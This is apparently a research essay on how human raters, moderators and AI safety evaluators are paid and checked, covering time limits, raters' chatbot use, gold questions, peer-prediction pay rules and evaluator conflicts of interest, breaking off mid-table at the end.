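The Atlanta inquiry allows some comparison between schools, because schools in the same district had the same bonus scheme. Investigators found no cheating at Morris Brandon Elementary, and the state flagged few or no classes for high numbers of erasures at several other schools. The bonuses and targets alone therefore don't explain who cheated. But a low number of erasures didn't guarantee honesty. The state flagged only 3.7 per cent of classes at Jackson Elementary, where two teachers said they might have accidentally given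 away answers by stressing certain words as they read aloud. The investigators counted both teachers as having cheated, so their totals include some people who may not have meant to cheat.

In the VA's national audit, whose results nobody independently verified, 13 per cent of the scheduling staff interviewed reported being told to enter the wrong date, and at least one person reported this at 76 per cent of facilities. These figures are compatible. If auditors interviewed ten people at each facility, and each independently had a 13 per cent chance of reporting such an instruction, they would find at least one at about 75 per cent of facilities. The practice could therefore have been widespread across the country while involving only a minority of the staff at most hospitals.

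## Paid raters and moderators in AI work

AI companies pay thousands of people to compare two answers to the same question, score answers for accuracy or style, and rewrite bad ones. The companies use the results to train and test their systems. They also pay moderators, who apply content rules and sometimes help train AI systems to filter out violent or hateful material.

Many of these people work for contractors. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. A union organiser estimated that Google's contractors might employ as many as 12,000 AI workers in all. Most accounts of the working conditions come from journalists and from the workers themselves. Researchers have also run experiments on similar tasks, usually with participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies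 for money.

### How contractors pay and check raters

Mindrift, a contractor that recruits "AI trainers", pays a fixed amount for each task that passes a quality check, however long the task takes. It pays nothing for a task that fails the check or expires before the worker submits it. The company advertises hourly rates, but these are based on how long it expects a task to take. If it expects a task to take 12 minutes and advertises $30 an hour, each task pays $6. A worker who finishes ten tasks in an hour then earns $60, and one who finishes three earns $18.

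Other contractors have similar or mixed pay terms. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a 2026 job advertisement for rating search results and other online content, lists estimated earnings of $14 an hour, but the company bases pay on completed tasks. Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, pays by the hour or by the task, at rates equivalent to $10 to $50 an hour.

Mercor, another contractor, advises AI companies to start with hourly pay. It warns that people paid per task rush through the instructions and choose easy tasks over hard ones, which skews the client's data. Mercor sells labour by the hour, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but Mindrift's terms do create the incentives it describes. Mercor also admits that hourly workers have little reason to be quick. One remedy it suggests is limiting the paid time for each task, although it notes that this discourages people from taking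 on complex ones.

Such a limit brings back part of the original problem. If a rater on $30 an hour can claim at most 10 minutes per task, a medical answer that takes 20 minutes to check pays $5, or $15 an hour. Some clients may pay nothing for tasks that run over. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who was not paid for such tasks after the client sharply cut the time allowed for each one.

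Quality scores can matter more to a rater than the pay for any one task, because they affect whether the rater gets more work. HumanSignal's *Conduct & confidentiality*, a help page for contractors, says that consistent quality keeps people on projects and brings invitations to new ones. Suppose a task pays $6 and the rater expects to earn another $2,000 from the project. A label that raises the chance of removal by one percentage point costs the rater $20 on average, so it may be safer to give the label the checker probably expects.

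Contractors offer ways to challenge decisions. HumanSignal has a formal appeals process, and Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes a trial in which workers can ask for further explanation of feedback from other workers. These don't always seem to help. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account over an alleged policy breach, didn't properly respond to questions, and never paid for the work.

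### What raters and moderators report

Raters have complained about time limits since at least 2023, when some had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes rating AI output under software that timed him, calculated his performance from those times, and gave a task to someone else if he took too long. As a government manager, he had told his staff to check their work two or three times, but as a rater he felt he had to rush.

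*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of US data workers. People who write about a bad job, or talk to a union about it, are not a random sample of raters. Their accounts are good evidence that such time limits exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong as a result.

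Raters may also have to judge answers they don't understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) reports that GlobalLogic's raters had been allowed to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A note disclosing that the rater isn't a doctor, for example, preserves useful information if whoever uses the rating reads it.

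GlobalLogic's content moderators had to maintain 97 per cent accuracy, according to Fraizer, while the company discouraged them from asking each other too many questions. A score like this can be noisy. If a checker reviews 100 of a moderator's decisions each month, a moderator who is right 97 per cent of the time will miss the target in about 35 per cent of months, and one who is right 98 per cent of the time will miss it in about 14 per cent.

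The score also depends on the checker being right. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology that simulated ratings based on five real datasets, which included judgements of chatbot safety. The researchers found that the usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and that reliable results reflecting the range of human opinion generally needed more than ten. If 30 per cent of careful raters would call an answer harmful and the official label is "safe", an accuracy score marks all of them wrong. They can avoid the penalty by learning to predict the official label, but then the client can't see that they disagree.

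### Raters who use AI to do the work

A rater who earns a fixed amount per task can save time by asking a chatbot to do it. In a study first published in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of Prolific workers used a language model when asked to summarise text. Preventing them from copying and pasting roughly halved that share.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether such behaviour depends on who checks the work. In November 2024 they asked 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs. They paid each person $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its photograph. They told about half the participants that a human would judge their captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Participants pasted text into 10.4 per cent of captions when they expected a human judge and 20.1 per cent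 when they expected ChatGPT.

Pasting is an imperfect sign of AI use, because people can paste their own words from another window or retype a chatbot's. When the researchers asked, 13 participants admitted to using a tool such as ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written. Twenty-nine people said it would, including 13 who had never pasted anything.

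The difference between the groups also came from fairly few people. Twenty-six participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and they account for roughly three-quarters of all the captions with pasted text. The difference is equivalent to about ten more people pasting text into every caption, so it is less certain than a comparison of over 4,000 captions might suggest.

It is also unclear whether the captions got worse. ChatGPT gave lower average grades to the people who expected it to judge them, but human graders gave them slightly higher ones. After Almog and colleagues adjusted for caption length, both ChatGPT and the human graders favoured the other group. This adjustment is debatable, because people who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions, and the extra detail may have been useful.

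Human graders gave higher marks to captions with pasted text, so a payer who rewards high marks may be rewarding the use of AI. This is gaming if the payer wants human work, but not necessarily if the payer only wants a good caption. Payers also have a strong reason to use AI judges, because grading all the captions cost $11.67 and a day of programming with ChatGPT, compared with $6,480 with three graduate students.

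We can't tell from these figures how many raters use AI now, because they come from older models and from writing tasks. A rater who only has to choose the better of two answers can consult a chatbot without pasting anything. There is some evidence of AI use in professional AI training. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people who trained OpenAI's systems had cheated with AI.

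### Checking an AI's suggestions

Some employers have an AI system label the data first, then pay people to correct the labels. This is usually faster, but workers can save effort by accepting whatever the AI suggests. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to influence how carefully people check. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as the output of an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

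Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others could reject a figure without correcting it. Those who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures, which fits the prediction that a reader who must give a reason for each flag will flag less. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68 per cent against 66, but a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants showed no change.

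Half the participants also heard, just before they started, that the most accurate 10 per cent would earn a bonus of £0.75. This had no meaningful effect on any measure of their work. But the incentive was weak, since a one-in-ten chance of winning was worth 7.5 pence on average, on top of £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues also think that many participants were already trying hard. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, which a bonus could not teach them.

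A larger incentive can change behaviour a lot without improving the work much. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. A worker who wants to earn as much as possible for the least effort accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, there is no penalty, and thinking costs the worker the equivalent of 1 penny. The worker would be right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent. Thinking then earns 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 pence on average, while accepting earns 3.6 pence, so the worker accepts the less accurate answer.

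The researchers tried to correct this with a bonus for solving the problem alone. They asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted pictures in five minutes, assigning 60 to each of three pay rules. In the table, the bonus is paid only for a right answer.

| | 6p per right answer | 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
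| Chose to solve it alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Average pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers outright. But under the flat 3 pence bonus, people often chose to solve the picture alone and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must be honest, because a person and an AI can both identify a picture correctly, but several participants said they chose to solve pictures just to get the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI.

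In the worked example, copying the AI's answer under the flat bonus earns 60 per cent of 6 pence, or 3.6 pence, the same as accepting it earned before. Thinking still earns 3.5 pence, so the worker has as much reason as before to use the AI's answer and needs only a few more clicks to hide it. An employer who tracked how often workers chose the option to think for themselves would see a large improvement, even though workers were still copying the AI.

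People were more accurate when the bonus was aimed at pictures where the AI was unsure, especially on pictures that people usually recognise better than the AI, where accuracy was 57 per cent instead of 50. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences in accuracy as significant, but they were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. People under this bonus also worked more slowly, identifying roughly 15 pictures correctly in the five minutes, compared with 16 under the original pay rule.

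### Whether pay crowds out care

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies rely too much on money to get good data from people. In this account, workers start with some interest in the task, but payment gradually leads them to see it as something they do only for money. Splitting the work into small, repetitive pieces makes it even less meaningful. As quality drops, employers add bonuses and controls, which further weaken workers' interest and encourage shortcuts such as using a chatbot.

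They support this with a 1973 experiment in which preschool children who liked drawing were promised a reward for it. Once the reward was gone, these children chose to draw less than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia, whose volunteers produce valuable text without pay. They would keep payment, but in a supporting role, and suggest collecting more data through games that people enjoy.

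*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly direct test of whether performance pay crowds out care. The researchers recruited 1,491 people who had agreed to help with a charitable task and asked them to write a fundraising message for a food bank. Some could earn up to $1 depending on how highly judges rated the message, plus $10 if it was among the best 20. If performance pay does crowd out care, those offered the bonus should have put less effort into anything it didn't cover.

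Performance pay increased the time participants spent on the message by about 42 seconds, or 14 per cent, when they expected human judges, and by 26 seconds when they expected an AI judge. It did not reduce their effort on an optional extra task or their donations to the charity. The extra time may not have made the messages much better, because time and quality were only weakly related.

The experiment counts against the idea that performance pay quickly destroys motivation. It is weaker evidence about Santy and colleagues' main worry, that motivation wears away over months of repetitive work. A few minutes of writing for a food bank is also very different from reading abusive messages all day. A better test would randomly assign raters to different kinds of pay and follow them for a year.

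Other results suggest that motivation does matter. When Abel and colleagues told volunteers that an AI would judge their messages, those less committed to the cause spent 12 to 14 per cent less time writing, with or without performance pay, while the more committed spent about as long as before. In the captioning experiment, people also behaved differently depending on the judge, although the pay was the same, and those with a human judge said a high score would make them happier.

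The two experiments on checking AI suggestions can be explained without crowding out. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no clear effect in either direction, and Holstein and colleagues' participants did what they were paid for, as the multitask model predicts. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and others, which found that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort helps. That would explain why a bonus can make people write for longer but not help them understand emissions rules.

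Wikipedia is a poor model for much safety work. Its volunteers choose subjects that interest them, whereas one moderator Fraizer interviewed worked on filtering material that included child sexual abuse. Few people would do this work for enjoyment, and employers should probably not hire those who would. A fixed hourly wage with enough time for each item is a more realistic way to address Santy and colleagues' concern.

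### Errors to expect in safety labels

When flagging takes extra work, safety labels, which record whether an AI's answer is harmful, are likely to suffer more from missed problems than from false alarms. An accuracy score can hide the missed problems. Suppose again that 20 out of 1,000 answers are harmful. A rater who can flag an answer with one click catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 harmless ones, making 53 errors, for an accuracy of 94.7 per cent. The employer then requires a written reason for each flag. The rater now catches 14 harmful answers and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, so accuracy rises to 97.4 per cent even though more harmful answers are missed.

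Under a 97 per cent target, this rater goes from failing to passing even though they now miss six harmful answers instead of four. The employer should therefore score missed harms and false alarms separately, and include enough harmful gold questions to measure the misses.

Time limits probably make raters miss the harms that take longest to find. A rater can spot an insult in seconds, but may need ten minutes to notice that the fourth step of a chemistry answer is dangerous. Time pressure may also make raters more likely to accept an AI's suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others, which found that people's judgements stay closer to an AI's initial suggestion when they have less time. Their own experiment can't show how much time matters, because participants chose how long to spend. Those who took longer were no more accurate in a simple comparison, but they were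 more accurate in the model that allowed for other differences.

Extra time won't help raters who lack the necessary knowledge. The 31 per cent detection rate for errors that required an understanding of emissions rules suggests that generalists may also judge medical or chemical answers poorly. An employer could send those answers to specialists instead.

If many raters used the same chatbot, they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters each independently miss a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, so that a majority of them miss it only about 10 per cent of the time. If all three instead rely on the same chatbot, and it misses 20 per cent of harmful answers, so will the majority. The raters will also agree perfectly, which may look like evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that when workers all see the same AI suggestion, agreement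 between them may overstate the quality of their work.

None of these experiments measured how time limits or accuracy targets change safety labels. The emissions study measured missed errors in tables of numbers, and the Google research used safety ratings but varied the number of raters, not their pay or time. A company that employs raters could test this quite cheaply by giving the same 1,000 answers, including 200 that specialists have confirmed as harmful, to groups of raters with different time limits and pay rules, and counting the harmful answers each group misses.

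## Paying for accuracy when the right answer is hard to check

An employer can count the harmful answers that a rater misses only if somebody knows which answers are harmful. Sometimes later events reveal the truth, and sometimes specialists have already settled a few cases, but often nobody knows. For each situation, economists and computer scientists have designed pay rules intended to make honest, careful work the most profitable choice.

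### When the truth comes out later

Suppose a rater states the chance, r, that an answer is harmful, and the employer later finds out whether it was. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the employer can pay, in dollars,

pay = 1 − (r − y)²

A rater who believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of proving harmful, and says so, earns $0.91 if it does and $0.51 if it doesn't, an average of $0.79. Saying 1 would earn the rater either $1 or nothing, an average of $0.70. For any belief p, reporting r instead lowers the rater's average pay by (r − p)² dollars, so an honest report always has the highest average pay. Economists call a payment formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

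Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that honesty still pays best when each answer has only some chance of being checked. If specialists examine a random 5 per cent of answers, exaggerating costs the rater a twentieth as much on average, and the employer can make up for this by multiplying the payments by 20. But the choice of which answers to check must not depend on what the rater said. If specialists check only the answers that raters passed, an unsure rater can avoid a check by flagging the answer.

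The rule also encourages honesty more than effort. If 2 per cent of answers are harmful, a rater who reads nothing can honestly say 0.02 every time and earn an average of $0.98 per answer. A rater who reads every answer and judges it perfectly earns $1 per answer, so eight hours spent reading 1,000 answers adds less than $20. Multiplying each payment by ten and subtracting $9 would raise that gain to $196, but a rater who said 0.02 about an answer that proved harmful would then owe the employer $8.60.

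Safety judgements often can't be checked against a later outcome. If a company withholds an AI system because an evaluator thinks it dangerous, nobody finds out what would have happened. If the company releases it, the system may give somebody a workable recipe for a poison that they never use, so the lack of a victim doesn't show that the answer was harmless. Other outcomes take many years to appear, and the experiment with loan officers found that delay weakens an incentive.

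Lehmann describes a worse problem with forecasts of disaster. Suppose a company asks a manager how likely it is to go bankrupt, and promises to pay at the end of the quarter based on the forecast's accuracy. If the manager reports a probability r, they earn 1 − r² if the company survives and nothing if it goes bankrupt, because it can no longer pay. The manager therefore does best by reporting zero, however bad things look. Similarly, experts who estimate the risk of a global catastrophe have little to gain from a payment that arrives after it.

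### Questions with known answers

Gold questions let a company score a rater without waiting, but they cover only a sample of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models how raters respond. Each rater chooses how much care to take, which the company can't see. The company marks the rater's answers to n gold questions, uses them to estimate the rater's care, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

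If raters never adjusted their care, extra gold questions would quickly make the test reliable. For example, if a rater who deserves the bonus had a 1 in 10 chance of missing it with 25 questions, that chance would shrink exponentially, to about 1 in 10,000 with 100. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can save effort by taking slightly less care, so strategic raters take less care until they are close to the pass mark, where many results still depend on luck. A company that wants to keep them at a particular level of care has to set the pass mark close to that level, so results depend on luck just as much.

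Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only on the order of 1/√(n log n), and that no contract of this kind can do better in general. If that rate held exactly in the example, raising the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 would cut the chance of wrongly missing the bonus from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 25. More gold questions help, but careful raters will still sometimes lose the bonus and will want higher pay for that risk.

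The model also suggests that gold questions should have answers that are certain and should look like ordinary items. If careful people disagree about an answer, a "wrong" choice shows little about a rater's care. To find such questions, Liu and colleagues used a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and selected the pairs for which its predictions were most confident.

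They tried these questions on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee. For 45 people, the gold questions looked ordinary. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, which is a common attention check in surveys. The table shows people's accuracy on the other seven pairs.

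| Type of gold question | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better. The gap was about four percentage points wider, or less than a third of a question per person, which could easily be chance with so few people. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results are weak evidence of who would judge a difficult case well.

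That last limit matters for safety work because a question with an obvious answer tests a rater's attention rather than their specialist knowledge. Specialists can write harder gold questions, but they must be sure of the answers.

Harmful answers also need to be much more common among the gold questions than in ordinary work, or a rater could pass by calling everything safe. Suppose the employer mixes 100 gold questions, 50 of which have harmful answers, with 1,000 ordinary questions, 20 of which have harmful answers. Any harmful answer a rater finds then has a 50 in 70 chance, or 71 per cent, of belonging to a gold question. That strongly deters raters from hiding harmful answers, though only for the kinds of harm that the gold questions include. Raters may also start to expect harm and flag more harmless answers.

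### How raters can find the gold questions

Gold questions are expensive to write, so employers reuse them, and raters who share information can notice the repetition. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) designed a browser plug-in that detects this repetition. It converts each question on the screen into a short code and sends the code to a shared server, which counts how often each code appears.

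Suppose a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary questions, each given to three people. Everyone who joins has to answer ten gold questions as an entry test. By the time 50 people have joined, each gold question has appeared five times on average, but no ordinary question can appear more than three times.

Checco and colleagues simulated the plug-in using records of a real job in which 336 people classified political sentences. They assumed that everyone used it and answered only the questions it marked. In some simulations, people finished in about a fifth of the original time, and their average accuracy score stayed above the 70 per cent they needed to keep working. The employer would have unknowingly paid for many unread questions. If only a tenth of the workers had used the plug-in, they would have saved hardly any time.

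Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment, 244 people classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes, some using a plug-in that marked every gold question. Those with the plug-in spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the rest. They averaged 87.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 per cent for those without it, and took about as long overall. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions were tests may have made the work less stressful. But the employer had supplied the plug-in, so workers may have suspected that it recorded how they used it. People who install such a tool themselves to save time may act more like the simulated workers.

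Workers can also learn from gold questions if the employer doesn't hide them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a test of several standard quality methods on a task that involved drawing boxes on images. Of these, only visible gold questions, which gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy, improved quality.

An employer who wants to keep gold questions secret can write more of them. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent would add 54 per cent to the cost of a job. Keeping the same raters for longer also helps, because fewer newcomers have to take the entry test. Looking for people who rush through ordinary questions is cheaper, but it also catches honest people who work fast.

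### Paying raters to agree

When nobody knows any of the answers, an employer can still pay raters a bonus for agreeing with each other. Lehmann traces this method to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same word. A rater who notices something the others miss loses money by saying so.

The bonus can also reward people for not looking. Suppose 2 per cent of an AI system's answers are harmful, and honest raters judge 95 per cent of both harmful and harmless answers correctly. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

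0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

A rater who always says "safe" agrees with an honest rater whenever the honest one says "safe" too:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

At 10 cents per agreement, the honest rater earns $90.50 for 1,000 answers, and the rater who reads nothing earns $93.20. If both raters always say "safe", they earn $100 each.

Even an honest rater who has already done the reading can expect to earn less by flagging an answer than by calling it safe. Most flags in this example are false alarms, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. A rater who thinks an answer is harmful should therefore expect another honest rater to flag it only 30 per cent of the time, so calling it safe wins the bonus 70 per cent of the time.

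### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction pays raters for how well their reports predict one another, not simply for matching. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will say, and using a proper scoring rule to set the pay. In the example, the employer would treat a flag as a forecast that the other rater has a 30.1 per cent chance of flagging the answer, and "safe" as a forecast that the chance is 5.1 per cent.

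Under the scoring rule used earlier, a rater who thinks an answer is harmful now expects $0.79 for flagging it and $0.73 for calling it safe. A rater who thinks it is harmless expects $0.89 for flagging it and $0.95 for calling it safe. So honesty pays best if the other raters are honest. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing strategy alone.

To calculate those forecasts, the employer has to know how common harm is and how accurate raters are. Honesty is one equilibrium, but another is for everybody to always say "safe". Each rater then earns almost $1 per answer, compared with an average of $0.94 when everybody is honest. A single rater who starts flagging harmful answers earns only $0.91 for each answer flagged.

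Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with both problems by using each rater's answers to several questions:

reward = agreement on this item − agreement expected by chance

The employer estimates chance agreement from how often the two raters give each answer on other items. Honest raters in the example say "safe" 93.2 per cent of the time and "harmful" 6.8 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.932² + 0.068² = 0.873. Their average reward is 0.905 − 0.873 = 0.032. A rater who always says "safe" when paired with an honest rater earns an average of 0.932 − 0.932 = 0, and two raters who always say "safe" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for all raters to work hard and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays them more.

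The proof assumes that raters can't collude, that they are right at least half the time when they try, and that they make mistakes independently. Raters who copy the same chatbot violate the last assumption. They always agree, so if the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, each earns 1 − 0.873 = 0.127, four times as much as an honest reader.

The reward for honest rating is also small, and it shrinks as harmful answers become rarer. In the example, the employer would have to offer about $3.15 per point to pay an average of 10 cents per answer. A rater would then gain 40 cents for each agreement and lose $2.75 for each disagreement. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, the rate would have to rise to about $62 per point. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding a fixed sum would prevent negative payments, but raters could collect that sum without reading anything.

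None of this helps a chemist who recognises a danger that the other raters miss. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, tried to remove the bias towards consensus by asking each person to give an answer and estimate how others will answer, then rewarding answers that are more common than predicted. If raters predict that 2 per cent will flag a recipe and 10 per cent do, those who flagged it score well despite being in the minority. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the method's guarantee requires very many raters per item, which would make most labelling too expensive.

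### Peer prediction with real people

These proofs show that honesty can be an equilibrium, but not that people will choose it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment to test whether they do. In each of 20 or 30 rounds, every player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and then claimed to have received one kind or the other. The computer set the players' pay by comparing their claims.

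In one version, three players could earn $1.50 each by all claiming to have M&M's, compared with an average of $0.91 if all were honest. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims. By the end, all the players were claiming M&M's in about 46 per cent of games, and all were honest in only 5 per cent. The researchers then changed the payments so that four players who all made the same claim earned $0.15. This stopped nearly all the coordination, but no game ended with everyone honest.

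Other people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Peer prediction therefore seems to have encouraged people who would otherwise have told the truth to look for a strategy. The comparison isn't perfect, because people on flat pay also had no other players to watch or imitate. Honesty also took no effort in this game, since players only had to look at a sweet, whereas a rater on flat pay can save hours by not reading. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. They also tested an older payment rule than Dasgupta and Ghosh's. Identical claims would have earned nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

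Other evidence is more encouraging. Gao and colleagues cite a survey by John and others that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Psychologists given an incentive based on Prelec's method admitted to more of these practices than the comparison group. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and others in which 1,284 people made forecasts. One group earned more for accurate forecasts, and another for matching the forecasts of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters. Both groups were more accurate than people without such incentives, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

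Lehmann notes that people in the second group may have treated the skilled team's forecasts as a good guide to the truth. The result is therefore better evidence for paying generalists to match specialists than for paying generalists to match each other. It also doesn't show that someone with unusual knowledge would reveal it, since the skilled team might not have that knowledge.

People may also collude on a larger scale than in Gao and colleagues' game. Charles Twardy, who helped run a forecasting project that used peer prediction, wrote in an online forum that organisers found a coordinated "attack" behind about a third of the surveys in one round. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment methods of this general kind, judged the evidence that they improve honesty "limited and generally weak", and did not recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that participants can't understand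 how they will be paid, which makes it hard for the incentive to work.

### Agreement about preferences

When raters say which of two answers they prefer, there may be no right answer to check against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that existing methods of quality control are hard to apply to such data. Agreement with the majority is a particularly doubtful standard if many raters have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of the kind companies use to train AI systems on human feedback. Removing the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

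The new majority isn't necessarily right, since some people may be inconsistent because they notice that a question is difficult. But on nearly a fifth of the prompts, a rater paid to match the majority would have had to give a different answer depending on whose answers the employer counted.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't require experts to write gold questions. Two AI models answer the same request, and the employer knows that one model is generally better. A rater who keeps preferring the weaker model's answers is probably less reliable, so the employer can give that rater's choices less weight. Because the answers can be new each time, raters can't detect the check by looking for repeated items. But the better model sometimes gives the worse answer, so a few choices in favor of the weaker model are only weak evidence that a rater is unreliable.

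Researchers have also used peer prediction to evaluate AI models instead of people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer scores well if it helps another model, which may be weaker, predict a third model's answer. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but the study doesn't test how paid human raters would respond to the same rule.

Employers could combine peer prediction with a small amount of expert checking. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted, reasonably accurate person has rated each item. But the incentive may be too weak to matter in practice. Suppose every ordinary rater always says "safe", and each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being compared with a trusted specialist's. A rater who starts reading carefully gains, on average,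 0.05 × 0.032 = 0.0016 points per answer. At $3.15 per point, that is half a cent for half a minute's work. To make careful reading worthwhile, the employer would have to pay for many more specialist judgements or offer much larger rewards.

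## How evaluators of AI safety are paid, and what the evidence implies

Formulas like these suit employers with thousands of answers to label. The people who judge whether an AI company's most advanced systems are safe do fewer, larger pieces of work, and their income depends on other things. Some are employees who own shares in the company. Others work for firms the company hires, or for nonprofits that are funded by donations but need the company's permission to see its systems.

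### Who pays for evaluation now

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, pointed out that nearly everyone at AI companies receives a substantial part of their pay in equity, including the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so employees who raise safety concerns risk losing a lot of money.

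Companies have also let outsiders test their models, usually without embedding them in the company. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but thinks governments or a pool should fund the work in the long term. Accenture may also work for other developers, and Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on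 embedded evaluation*.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also has a business group built around Anthropic's technology, which Anthropic expected to include about 30,000 Accenture professionals.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems, takes no money from AI companies. It runs on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and turns down gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. The companies do give it access to their models and "significant free tokens" for running them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

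METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that refusing the companies' money makes hiring harder because METR wants people who could otherwise work at those companies. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. Donors have been willing to pay for this so far, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

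OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors have different assignments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
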